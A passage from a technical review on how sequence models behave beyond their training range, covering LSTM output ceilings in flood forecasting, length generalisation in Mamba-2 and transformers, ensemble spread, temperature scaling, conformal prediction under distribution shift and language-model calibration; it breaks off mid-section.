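Training sets every W, U and b. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, tanh turns it into one between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

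The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state survives. A unit whose forget gate stays at 0.99 keeps 37% of its value after 100 days, long enough to carry information about winter snow into spring. At 0.5, it keeps less than 1% after a week. The candidate holds new information from the day's weather, and the input gate sets how much of it enters the cell state. The output gate then sets how much of the cell state, once tanh has squeezed it, passes into the hidden state. A final layer converts the hidden state into a flow:

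ŷₜ = b + Σ wⱼ hⱼ,ₜ

Here wⱼ is the weight on unit j and b is a constant, the bias.

### The output ceiling

Every hⱼ lies between −1 and 1. The sum is therefore largest when each unit with a positive weight is close to 1 and each unit with a negative weight is close to −1, which gives

ŷₜ < b + Σ |wⱼ|

For example, with a bias of 1 and weights of 2, −1.5 and 0.5, the output cannot reach 5 in any weather. Flood models usually work in rescaled units, so the result has to be converted back into a flow. The weights are fixed after training, so anyone who has them can calculate the limit without testing the model.

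Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) derived this limit in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* and showed that it depends on the training data. They trained one network on 531 river catchments in the United States, and only ten observed flows exceeded its limit in the ten-year test period. When they trained a separate network for each catchment, more than 6,000 flows exceeded the limit of the network for that river. Training on one river does not require weights large enough to predict floods bigger than that river has had. Of the 150 papers from 2021 to 2023 that Kratzert and colleagues surveyed, 122 nevertheless used single-catchment training.

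Training on many catchments does not remove the problem. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained five LSTMs of 64 units each on ten years of daily data from 196 Swiss catchments. They measured flow in millimetres per day, the volume of water divided by the catchment's area, so that it can be compared directly with rainfall. The average ceiling of the five networks was 73 mm/day. The training data contained 66 days with higher flows, up to 183 mm/day in a flood on the Chli Schliere stream in August 2005. Even after 20 passes through the whole dataset, the networks' weights were too small to reproduce those flows. Because every network has a ceiling, the networks may agree closely on a flow that is far too low.

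### Artificial storms in Switzerland

Baste and colleagues tested extrapolation by giving trained networks artificial storms, rather than withholding the largest floods from training as some hydrologists do. They picked 201 days of heavy rain between 2010 and 2015 in 25 catchments with a weather station in or near them. They replaced the rain on those days with the amount that the Swiss weather service expects once in 50, 100 or 300 years, falling over one, three or five days. Engineers use the same estimates to design bridges and drains.

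For comparison, they ran the same storms through a hybrid model. Each day, an LSTM sets the parameters for 16 versions of HBV instead of predicting the flow itself. HBV is a long-established model that represents a catchment as a series of tanks. The tanks conserve water, so rain that enters has to evaporate, stay in storage or run off.

The plain LSTM's highest flow was 60 mm/day, in response to 304 mm of rain in one day in the Magliaso-Ponte catchment. Even 1,000 mm a day for five days, a total above Switzerland's record for a whole year, did not produce a higher flow. In the three catchments with the strongest response, the 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than the 50-year storm. The LSTM's peak flow rose by 6% and the hybrid's by 51%. Across the strongest event in each of the 25 catchments, rain rose by 43%, the LSTM's peak by 25% and the hybrid's by 48%. The gap was smaller for three-day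 storms and smaller again for five-day storms, which have less rain on any one day.

As a storm grows, more of the ground becomes saturated, so hydrologists expect a larger share of the rain to run off, but in the LSTM that share fell.

Nobody has observed the river's response to these storms, so the experiment cannot measure the LSTM's error. We cannot treat the hybrid's output as the true response either. Its response is close to a straight line because of how its tanks work, while theory suggests a curve that steepens, and its highest output, 144 mm/day, was below the Chli Schliere flood. The artificial storms were also somewhat unnatural because Baste and colleagues changed the rain but not the temperature or sunshine, and applied rainfall estimates for a single point to whole catchments. The LSTM's ceiling holds for any input, so these limitations do not affect it.

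### Why the outputs stopped at 60

An LSTM reaches its ceiling only if every unit is at its limit at once. Baste and colleagues counted a unit's cell state as saturated when tanh(c) was above 0.9 or below −0.9. In the one-day storms, about 40% to 75% of units were saturated, and the share barely changed between the 50-year and the 300-year storm. A single day with 1,000 mm of rain did not saturate the remaining units.

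The equations help explain why. The input gate is always below 1 and the candidate is always between −1 and 1, so the amount one day's weather adds to or subtracts from any entry of the cell state is less than 1, however hard it rains. But tanh(c) does not reach 0.9 until c is about 1.47, so a unit that starts the day near zero cannot saturate in one day, though it can after three days of heavy rain. In the Pollegio-Campagna catchment, the highest number of saturated units rose from 32 of 64 in the one-day storms to around 51 in the three-day storms.

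The gates can also block the signal. If a unit's input gate has a negative weight on rainfall, more rain closes it further. Baste and colleagues found that in most one-day storms the input gate kept the extra rain out of the cell state or the forget gate discarded most of the history, so the network in effect lost water. The hybrid's internal LSTM saturated similarly, but it only sets parameters, and the extra water still had to go through the tanks.

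### Larger networks and more data

Baste and colleagues then quadrupled the number of units and added 531 US catchments to the training data. All figures are in mm/day.

| Units | Training data | Highest flow in training | Ceiling | Highest output in the artificial storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Switzerland | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Switzerland | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| 64 | Switzerland and US | 299 | 115 | 84 |
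| 256 | Switzerland and US | 299 | 193 | 110 |

Both changes helped, but the highest output rose less than the ceiling did. The largest network's ceiling was above the worst Swiss flood in its training data, yet its highest output was 110. Quadrupling the number of units raised the ceiling by only about two-thirds. Klotz, Baste and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between theoretical maximum prediction limits of the LSTM*, point out that more units would raise the ceiling if the weights were random, but that training makes the relationship more complicated.

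Changing the training objective had less effect. When Baste and colleagues added an extra penalty for the largest error, the ceiling rose above 100 mm/day, but the highest output at Magliaso-Ponte rose only from 60 to 63. Median NSE over the ordinary test period fell from 0.84 to 0.75. A newer design, the sLSTM, replaces σ in the input and forget gates with an unbounded exponential function. It needs other limits to keep its values under control, and its ceiling (66) and outputs were lower than the original LSTM's. Replacing the last tanh with an unbounded function made training unstable.

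The design guarantees a ceiling, and training determines how high it is. It is unclear why training left it so low. Baste and colleagues suggest that the extreme floods were too rare, at about 0.01% of the data, or that fitting them would have made predictions for ordinary days worse. Squared-error training and noisy measurements may also have contributed, and their experiments could not separate these causes.

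The weak response to extreme rain also appears outside small research networks. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a publicly released LSTM from the family behind a global flood-forecasting model, enlarging a storm in steps up to ten times the largest one in the record. The LSTM predicted that only 35 mm (7%) of the 526 mm of added rain would run off, while a reference model that tracks the water exactly gave between 56% and 100%. The soil in this imaginary catchment could hold at most 320 mm, so it could not have absorbed the rest. The LSTM also handled drought poorly, predicting a steady river flow of 0.3 mm/day through two years without rain.

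Li and colleagues had to invent the catchment and derive several of the LSTM's inputs, so part of the failure may come from an unfamiliar catchment rather than from extreme weather. They also tested a hybrid that builds in some physics by using HBV as its core. The hybrid passed the extreme-rain test but failed six others. For example, when snow fell as rain instead, its runoff changed by 35% of the rain, and the test permitted only 5%.

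### Sequences longer than any in training

The Swiss LSTM trained on 365-day windows, and a forecaster can always give it a window of that length, but a language model has to process the whole text, however long it is. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute recurrent models' failures on long texts to unexplored states, meaning states that never occurred in training.

Their definition of length generalisation is strict, based on the idea that additional context should never make predictions worse. Within the training length, the model's perplexity reaches its lowest value, p*, at position t*. The model generalises to length T if its perplexity stays at or below p* at every position from t* to T. If p* is 10 and perplexity later rises to 10.4, the model has failed.

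A model could meet this definition by ignoring everything except the most recent tokens, because it would then treat every long text as a short one. Recurrent models cannot easily do that, since old tokens stay mixed into the state. To measure their influence, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu introduced "effective remembrance". They have the model predict the next token twice, once from the whole text and once without the first t tokens, and compare the two sets of probabilities:

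EffRem(t) = ½ Σ |q(v | whole text) − q(v | text from token t on)|

The sum runs over every possible next token v. A value of 0 means the early tokens made no difference, and 1 means the two predictions do not overlap at all. If the model gives "river" 60% and "lake" 40% when it is given the whole text, but 90% and 10% without the beginning, effective remembrance is 0.3.

In most text, words from thousands of positions back should hardly affect the next word. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Mamba-2 on texts four times as long as those it was trained on, and found that removing just the opening tokens changed its predictions considerably. They concluded that the model had overfitted to the states that occur near the start of a text. Every training sequence began from a state of all zeros, and none was long enough for the state to move far from zero.

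Their main remedy is state passing, which starts each training sequence from the final state of another. One time in ten, the sequence still starts from a state of zeros so that the model can handle a new text. After 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens generalised to sequences of 128,000, and the opening tokens had less influence.

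After state passing, the distribution of the numbers in the state no longer drifted beyond the training length, and the model worked even though the numbers were larger than before at nearly every position. This suggests that the drift, rather than the size of the numbers, causes the failure. Another experiment supports this explanation. Starting from random noise with the same averages and variances as real final states repaired Mamba-2 models with 370 million and 780 million parameters, but not the one with 1.3 billion. The entries of a large model's state probably depend on one another in ways that independent noise does not reproduce.

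Better perplexity did not always mean the model could do the task. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained a small Mamba-2 to copy strings of 50 to 100 characters and tested it on strings of 300. State passing raised the share of correct characters from 27% to only 47%. Their experiments covered Mamba, Mamba-2 and two similar designs but not LSTMs, so it is not known whether state passing would help an LSTM flood model.

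### The role of training

Training for longer can make length generalisation worse. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that a Mamba-2 model kept its performance on long texts until it had processed more than 7.5 times the amount of text usually recommended for its size. Developers often train well past the recommended amount because doing so improves ordinary performance.

The same happens in transformers, which have no recurrent state. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on texts of 2,000 tokens and tested whether they could find information in texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Scores peaked during training and then fell. The decline started sooner with weight decay, a standard technique that pulls a network's weights towards zero. Unexplored states therefore cannot be the only reason sequence models fail on long inputs.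 Recurrent models and transformers both seem to overfit to the length of their training texts.

Dropout, which sets some of the numbers inside the network to zero at random during training, had the opposite effect. Vasylenko and colleagues took SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter transformer that had trained on 4,000-token texts, and trained it a little further. Without dropout, the model never found a fact planted in a text of 8,000 tokens. With dropout in its usual place, it found the fact 82% of the time at 8,000 tokens and 6% at 16,000. When they moved the dropout to just after a nearby rescaling step, the model found the fact every time in texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Dropout also helped Mamba-2, which went from never finding the fact at 16,000 tokens to always finding it.

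Finding one planted fact is an easy test, though. On RULER, a broader set of long-text tasks, the best-placed dropout raised SmolLM3's score at 32,000 tokens from 0 to about 26 out of 100, but lowered its score at the training length from 83.5 to 74.1.

Chance can also affect whether a recurrent model fails beyond its training range. *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration* (Thornton, Shey and Su, 2026) describes FRANK, a small recurrent network that a robotics company is developing. The researchers trained ten copies with the same design but different random starting weights to add up a stream of digits and report the last digit of the running total. Training streams had 5 to 20 digits. Six copies were still perfect on streams of two million digits. Another switched to a wrong rule after about 2,700 digits and then stayed at 68% accuracy,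 and the other three also made errors.

Recurrent models sometimes perform better than transformers beyond their training range. In *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026), a state space model and a transformer were trained to predict the behaviour of simple noisy systems from sequences of 30 steps. On sequences of 50 steps, the transformer's error rose clearly while the state space model's stayed fairly stable. Because 50 steps is less than twice the training length, this is only weak evidence of how the models would perform on much longer sequences.

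### Keeping track of swaps

Researchers have long studied these failures with artificial tasks, whose exact rules let them generate correct answers at any length. In 2022 Delétang and colleagues trained many kinds of network on short strings from formal languages and tested them on longer ones. LSTMs could apply a rule to longer strings if it needed only a fixed amount of memory or a simple counter. More complex rules required networks with added memory, such as a stack.

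*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used a task of this kind. Five people each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of people swap balls, and the model has to say who holds which ball at the end. Training examples had 2 to 10 swaps. Here, "recurrent" means that a transformer applies the same block of layers to the whole input once for each swap, instead of carrying a state along the sequence. The comparison model was an ordinary transformer with seven different layers and about the same amount of computation.

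Both models got every test example with 2 to 10 swaps completely right. For longer sequences, the share of completely right answers was as follows:

| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated block, 240,000 parameters | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Repeated block, 3.3 million parameters | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Fixed depth, 7 layers | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Fixed depth, 12 wider layers | 38.1% | 0.0% |

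With 40 to 80 swaps, all of them were close to zero. Repeating a block extended the range, and a larger block extended it further. Enlarging the fixed-depth model helped only when the number of swaps was just above the training range.

A constant error rate per swap cannot explain the fall from 90.6% to 4.6%. If the smaller repeated-block model were equally likely to make an error at every swap, 90.6% accuracy at around 15 swaps would imply an error rate of about 0.7% per swap, and accuracy at 30 swaps would be about 82%. So the error rate per swap must become much higher as the sequence grows. Each extra swap also repeats the block once more, and in training the block never ran more than ten times in a row. That fits the idea of unexplored states, although Jung and colleagues did not test it.

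The form of the input mattered as much as the model's design. The 90.6% came from a model that received each swap as a single token, with no explicit information about position. When Jung and colleagues added a standard numerical code for each token's position, accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps fell to 18.0%, probably because later positions had codes that never appeared in training. When they also spelled out each swap as a short sentence, accuracy fell to 0.3%. All three versions scored 100% on 2 to 10 swaps.

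Running the block more often than once per swap helped a little. In one medium-sized model, 25% more repetitions raised accuracy at 20–40 swaps from 20% to 29%. Further repetitions gave no more improvement, and extra repetitions did not restore accuracy at 40–80 swaps.

### What can be known from the design, and what the scores missed

Some of these limits follow from the design alone. Every LSTM with a linear output has a ceiling on what it can predict, and a single day of rain can change each entry of its cell state by only a limited amount beyond what the forget gate removes. Other limits depend on training. The same LSTM design can have a ceiling of 73 or 115 mm/day depending on its training data, and the same Mamba-2 can fail at 8,000 tokens or work at 128,000 depending on the initial states of its training sequences.

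The ceiling can refute a safety claim but not support one. If the claim covers floods of 100 mm/day, a ceiling of 73 refutes it without any testing. A ceiling of 193 does not support it, because the network with that ceiling never predicted more than 110 in the artificial storms and might not reach even 100 on a different river.

Ordinary test scores did not reveal the problem. The Swiss LSTM had a median NSE of 0.84, better than the hybrid's 0.79. Its typical error was also smaller on the 201 days of heavy rain before Baste and colleagues replaced the rainfall (1.08 mm/day against 1.22). Choosing by test results would therefore have favoured the model that stops responding to larger storms. Similarly, the version of SmolLM3 that could handle long texts scored lower on short ones, so choosing by short-text scores would have ruled it out.

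Suppose one model predicts every flow perfectly, and a second does the same but never predicts more than 60 mm/day. On any record in which the river stays below 60, their forecasts are identical, and so are their scores. More test data from the same range cannot distinguish them. Even a perfect score cannot distinguish such models, as the three versions of the ball-swapping model show.

Testing slightly outside the training range is better but can still mislead. Thornton and colleagues also trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, on their digit task. At ten times the training length, it averaged 96.8% accuracy, compared with FRANK's 96.6%. At 100,000 times, no copy of the GRU scored above 30.3%. Poor results at ten times the training length predicted collapse at greater lengths, but good results there did not predict success. Of 13 trained networks that scored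 at least 90% at ten times the training length, seven were perfect at 100,000 times and two did no better than guessing.

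## Does a model's uncertainty grow when conditions become unfamiliar?

Errors in new conditions do less harm if the model's stated uncertainty rises with them, because people can then rely less on its forecasts. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on data that differed more and more from the training data. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, worked on familiar data but frequently failed under even a moderate shift, as *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Ensembles held up better, but in record floods the spread of an ensemble's forecasts can fall far short of the actual errors.

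### Ensemble spread in record floods

Gallant and Wilson trained ten LSTMs on the same river flows from western Canada, recorded between 1980 and 2005. Each network had 256 units and took as input a year of daily rainfall and temperature, and fixed facts about the catchment, such as its area and slope. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Gallant and Wilson then compared the average of the ten forecasts with the flows recorded from 2013 to 2022.

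Their ratio of error to spread, which they call the "under-dispersion factor", is 1 when errors are as large as the spread implies. It rose steadily as flows became rarer in each catchment's training record:

| Observed flow, compared with 1980–2005 | Days, summed over catchments | Under-dispersion factor |
|---|---|---|
| Above the 90th percentile | 100,974 | 5.65 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 55,212 | 6.79 |
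| Above the 99th percentile | 13,295 | 10.40 |
| Above the 99.5th percentile | 7,185 | 11.99 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | 2,023 | 14.41 |
| Above the historical maximum | 603 | 17.93 |

Flows above the 99.9th percentile were also 2.3 times as common in the test period as expected from the training record.

The factor leaves out part of the error because it uses the standard deviation of the errors, which ignores any average error shared by a group of days. On the 10% of days with the highest observed flows, the forecasts were on average 1.3 mm/day too low.

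The factor of 17.93, however, describes days that turned out to break the record. Gallant and Wilson grouped the days in the table by the flow that occurred, which a forecaster can't do in advance. Some days are in the top group because the river rose much higher than forecast, so this grouping favours days with large errors. When Gallant and Wilson grouped days by predicted flow instead, the factor for the top tenth fell from 5.76 to 4.27, and the average error fell from 1.3 to 0.25 mm/day. A forecaster who sees a high predicted flow should therefore expect errors of about four times the spread.

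Grouping by predicted flow did not remove the trend. The factor was 2.1 on the tenth of days with the lowest forecasts and about twice that on the tenth with the highest. Across the lower nine-tenths of days, the typical error grew in proportion to the spread raised to the power 1.30 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.41), so when the spread doubles, the error becomes about 2.5 times as large. The ensemble's uncertainty increases, but too slowly to keep up with its error.

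Multiplying every spread by the same number cannot fix this, because a multiplier that suits ordinary days will be too small at high water and too large at low water. Gallant and Wilson recommend a correction that depends on flow, but forecasters would have no past errors to fit it with for flows above the historical maximum.

Some of the gap may come from the river gauges. Hydrologists usually estimate extreme flows from the water level, using a curve fitted to smaller flows. Gallant and Wilson cite typical errors of 10% to 20% at high flows and argue that these cannot explain such a steep rise in the factor. They did not measure the gauges' contribution, so the factor shows how far the spread falls short of the total error, including errors in the observations. Every LSTM also has an output ceiling, which may add to the gap, but Gallant and Wilson did not calculate the ceilings of their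 ten networks.

A standard check would have missed the problem, because the spread ranked errors well over the whole test set, though only a little better than predicted flow did. The ranking was weaker among the tenth of days with the highest observed flows. Removing the 10% of these days with the largest spread left 61% of the original error, while a perfect ranking would have left 21%. Removing the days with the highest predicted flow instead left 67%. The factor was above 1 in all 269 catchments. During a flood, forecasters can see the spread but not yet the error, so they cannot tell that the spread is too small.

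### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities of a model that chooses among categories. Before it gives probabilities, such a model computes a score, or logit, for each category. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before converting the logits to probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zₖ is the logit for category k. If a model gives "flood" a logit of 3 and "no flood" a logit of 0, the probability of a flood is 95% with T = 1 and 82% with T = 2. Developers choose the T that gives the best log score on held-out examples with known outcomes. Changing T does not change the order of the categories by probability, so accuracy stays the same.

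Temperature scaling assumes that events follow forecasts with a given logit as often in deployment as in the held-out data. If conditions change and floods follow only 60% of forecasts with a logit of 3, the right temperature for those forecasts is about 7.4. Developers cannot determine this temperature without outcomes from the new conditions.

Most recent tests of whether the correction still works after a shift use image models, so they provide only indirect evidence about sequence models. Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperatures on 400 clean satellite images per dataset and added artificial cloud to the test images. At the third of five cloud levels, accuracy across 16 models had fallen from 84% to 34%. In the models pre-trained on satellite or aerial images, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it.

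Recalibration can even worsen calibration under a shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several recent image models were underconfident on familiar photographs. Confidence usually rises relative to accuracy under a shift, which partly cancelled these models' underconfidence. Temperature scaling on clean photographs removes that underconfidence beforehand, so it can no longer offset the rise. For a model called EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of image corruption and by 0.034 at the highest.

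Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied real shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner, in eight tasks. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to the tasks, to the data used for recalibration. This improved single models' calibration under shift but often worsened it on familiar images. In ensembles, the extra photographs often worsened calibration in both settings. A developer preparing for a possible shift may therefore have to accept worse calibration in ordinary use.

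### Calibration and sequence length

A single temperature can fail to calibrate a sequence model even when the subject and style of the text stay the same. Leathart and Polaczuk (2020), in *Temporal Probability Calibration*, had models judge from part of a review whether the whole review was favourable. They compared a GRU, the transformer BERT, and a network that averages the words and ignores their order. On film reviews, the GRU was less well calibrated on longer texts, and the other two on shorter ones.

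The GRU's problem may come from the way Leathart and Polaczuk summed its hidden states over all the words before passing the result to the final layers. Such a sum can grow with the length of the text, which could push the probabilities for long reviews too close to 0 or 1. They did not test this explanation, and it would not apply to a recurrent model that uses only its last state.

Their remedy was to let the correction vary with length. They multiplied the logits by

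g(t) = γ − α exp(−βt − s)

where t is the length of the text so far and γ is the value that the multiplier approaches as the text grows. The other three numbers determine where the multiplier starts and how quickly it changes. Leathart and Polaczuk fitted all four on reviews cut off at different points. The ECE, averaged over ten training runs, was as follows:

| Model and reviews | No correction | One temperature | Correction varies with length |
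|---|---|---|---|
| Word-averaging network, films | 0.107 | 0.110 | 0.034 |
| Word-averaging network, food | 0.048 | 0.152 | 0.037 |
| GRU, films | 0.076 | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| GRU, food | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.038 |
| BERT, films | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.085 |
| BERT, food | 0.172 | 0.157 | 0.162 |

A single temperature raised the ECE in five of the six cases. The correction that varied with length gave a lower ECE than the single temperature in five cases and a better log score in all six. For the GRU and BERT, the differences in ECE were mostly small compared with the variation between training runs, so only the word-averaging network shows a clear gain on that measure. These are small models by current standards, but the experiment shows why testers should check calibration separately at each length. If a model is overconfident on short texts and underconfident on long ones, a single temperature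 that improves calibration on one will worsen it on the other.

### What ensembles can detect

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several copies of a classifier. If five copies give a message a 99%, 99%, 95%, 60% and 30% chance of being urgent, the ensemble gives it 77%. Developers hope the copies will agree on familiar inputs, where the training data determine the answer, and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

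Errors shared by every copy of the model in an ensemble do not show up as disagreement, and adding copies does not reduce them. An ensemble therefore helps in unfamiliar conditions only if those conditions make its copies disagree. Copies with the same design and training data may instead all make the same mistake.

An older study of language tasks, *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022), found both outcomes. It compared LSTMs with versions of BERT in English, Danish and Finnish. The English models sorted requests to a voice assistant into categories, and the unfamiliar inputs were requests that fit none of the training categories. On familiar requests, a single LSTM had a calibration error of 0.49, measured with a metric related to the ECE. An ensemble of LSTMs had an error of 0.09, and the best version of BERT had an error close to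 zero.

The single LSTM was more uncertain about an unfamiliar request than about a familiar one in 88% of random pairs. The figure was 92% for the ensemble and 88% for the best-calibrated BERT. In the Danish test, models trained to find names in news articles were tested on tweets. The LSTM's figure there was 50%, the same as chance, and only versions of BERT did noticeably better. The test used just 109 tweets, but the contrast suggests that an LSTM's uncertainty can increase when the kind of request is new without increasing when the style changes.

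These results do not show that transformers are inherently better calibrated than LSTMs, because only the transformers were pretrained. Ulmer and colleagues had too little data to train transformers from scratch, so they used versions of BERT already trained on large collections of text. More training data for the task sometimes made the uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar text worse.

### Conformal prediction

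For a model that chooses among categories, conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers rather than a range. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Set aside n examples with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. Give each example a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α. Put the scores in order from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold q.
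4. For a new input, list every answer with a score no higher than q.

With 99 examples and a miss rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.6, the set includes every answer the model gives at least 40% probability. If a new example comes from the same process as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate.

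The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new example with any of the old ones would not change the probabilities. Under a distribution shift, the new score may be much more likely to have rank 100 than rank 1.

In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) trained six open language models to sort network traffic into normal activity and four kinds of attack. On traffic from the same dataset, the models' sets of possible answers missed the right one only 3% to 5% of the time. Li then tested each model with the same threshold on a second dataset, and repeated the experiment with the datasets swapped. In all 12 tests, none of the 2,000 sets contained the right answer.

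Two of the models still chose the right category for 77% to 78% of the new traffic. Their sets failed because the models had been almost certain on familiar traffic, which made the thresholds extremely strict. For Qwen-3 32B, one of the other models, an answer needed a probability of at least 98.8% to enter the set. On 2,000 examples from the other dataset, the highest probability it gave to any right answer was 86.6%.

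This failure was easy to notice because between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, which an operator can see without knowing the right answers. The sets were empty because the models became less confident. If the models had been confidently wrong, each set would have contained one wrong answer and looked normal. In the test with the fewest empty sets, about 4% of sets did contain only wrong answers.

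The simplest conformal forecasts of river flow lack even this warning. The score is the size of the error, and the range is the forecast plus or minus q, so it is never empty. If q is 2 mm/day, the range is 4 mm/day wide in both a drought and a record flood.

Thresholds transferred much better in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested a safety check for medical summaries written by a language model. A second language model scores each sentence of the original document for importance and for whether the summary covers it. The system then shows clinicians the sentences that seem both important and missing. Bedi and colleagues set the two thresholds using a method related to conformal prediction, aiming for 95% confidence that the system would hide, on average, no more than 15% of the real omissions in a document.

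The researchers moved the thresholds between five datasets, ranging from short radiology reports to scientific articles. In 19 of 20 transfers, the average share of hidden omissions stayed within the limit, and in the remaining one it was 15.5%. The thresholds had a large safety margin to begin with, leaving only 2% to 10% of omissions hidden on their original datasets. This margin meant more reading for clinicians, because the system showed them between 26% and 72% of the original sentences. A system that showed them every sentence would pass any transfer test but be useless. The results also depend on another language model, GPT-5, which classified omissions as real or not.

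The difference in margins probably explains much of the contrast with Li's results. Another likely reason is that Li's models had trained on traffic from one dataset, whereas Bedi and colleagues scored every dataset with the same general-purpose model. Its scores may have changed less between datasets. The guarantee did not apply in either experiment, so a developer could not have relied on it to predict which thresholds would transfer.

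Even within one dataset, a change in document length can push the error rate above its target. Bedi and colleagues also set a threshold for flagging unsupported claims in summaries, aiming for no more than 15% of documents to contain an unflagged one. When they set the threshold on short hospital discharge documents and tested it on long ones, the figure was 17.5%, compared with 12.7% when they split the documents at random. The other four datasets stayed within the limit. Longer documents allow more chances for error. If each sentence has an independent 1% chance of containing an unflagged false claim, the chance of at least one is about 10% in a 10-sentence summary and 26% in a 30-sentence summary.

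### When forecasts can be corrected

Whether developers can correct a model's probabilities depends on what has changed. Label shift is the easiest case. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an event are its base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Label shift changes only the base rate, so the correction adds the same amount to the log-odds of every forecast:

logit(p_new) = logit(p_old) + logit(π_new) − logit(π_old)

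Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)) and π is the base rate. If the base rate rises from 20% to 35%, the correction multiplies the odds of every forecast by 2.15. A forecast of 10% becomes 19%, 50% becomes about 68%, and 90% becomes 95%. The corrected forecasts are calibrated if the old ones were.

Developers can sometimes estimate the new base rate before they have any new outcomes. Suppose a model flags 80% of messages from patients with flu and 10% of other messages. When 20% of messages are from patients with flu, it flags 24% of all messages. If the share that it flags rises to 34.5%, then under label shift the new base rate must be

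(0.345 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.35

The calculation gives the wrong answer if something else changed. A cold with similar symptoms could raise the share of false alarms from 10% to 23%, and the model would again flag about 34.5% of messages. The developers would then raise every forecast even though flu was no more common than before, and they could discover the mistake only from new diagnoses.

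Under covariate shift, where only the inputs change, a developer can recalibrate by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. If days of heavy rain become three times as common relative to other days, each such day in the calibration data should count three times as much. This works only if the old data contain enough similar days, so it can't help with a storm larger than any on record.

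Concept shift cannot be corrected without new outcomes. Suppose a model forecasts a 40% chance of flooding after a certain amount of rain. A new dam might reduce the true chance to 20%, while new roads and car parks might increase it to 60%. The rain and the model's outputs are the same in both cases, so any correction based on them alone would also be the same, and would be wrong in at least one case. Comparing ensemble members, measuring how unusual the inputs are or applying a conformal threshold cannot solve this, because none of these methods uses data on the new relation between rain and floods.

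Once outcomes are known, developers can refit a temperature or a threshold. Li recommends recalibrating on data from the new environment or using adaptive conformal inference, which enlarges the prediction sets after misses and shrinks them after successes. These methods adjust after failures, so they offer little protection against the first one. They can also be slow when the relevant forecasts are rare. If the dam has reduced the chance of a flood from 40% to 20%, 50 forecasts of 40% would be followed by about ten floods instead of 20. That gap is nearly three standard errors, enough to be fairly sure that something has changed. But if the model makes such a forecast five times a year, collecting 50 takes ten years.

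## Are language models calibrated, and does it carry over to new tasks?

Testers have several ways to get a probability that a language model's text is right, but these probabilities do not all refer to the same event. A flood model that forecasts a 40% chance of flooding, by contrast, gives one probability for one event.

### Four ways to get a probability

Suppose a model picks option B in a multiple-choice question.

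| Method | What the tester does | What the probability refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads the probability that the model gave to the token "B" | The next token being "B" |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model how likely its answer is to be right | The answer being right |
| Agreement | Asks the question ten times and counts how often the answer is B | Another attempt giving the same answer |
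| Trained predictor | Fits a small model to questions with known results | The answer being right, on questions like those |

In a variant of token probability called P(True), the tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true". Agreement between repeated answers doesn't measure correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten has an agreement of 100%.

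The usual trained predictor is a linear probe. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network after the model has read the question, and converts the sum into a probability. Running a probe takes less computation than generating a single token, while measuring agreement requires generating ten full answers. But developers need questions with known answers to set the probe's weights.

Testers who ask a model to state its confidence can word the request in many ways. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that the wording has large effects and that no way of asking works best everywhere.

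### One answer or the whole question

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong answer on the next. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two kinds of calibration. Response calibration compares confidence with whether a particular answer was right, while capability calibration compares it with μ, the model's chance of getting the question right on any one attempt. They estimated μ from 100 attempts per question.

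The two are linked by a simple formula, in which both scores are Brier scores:

capability score = expected response score − average of μ(1 − μ)

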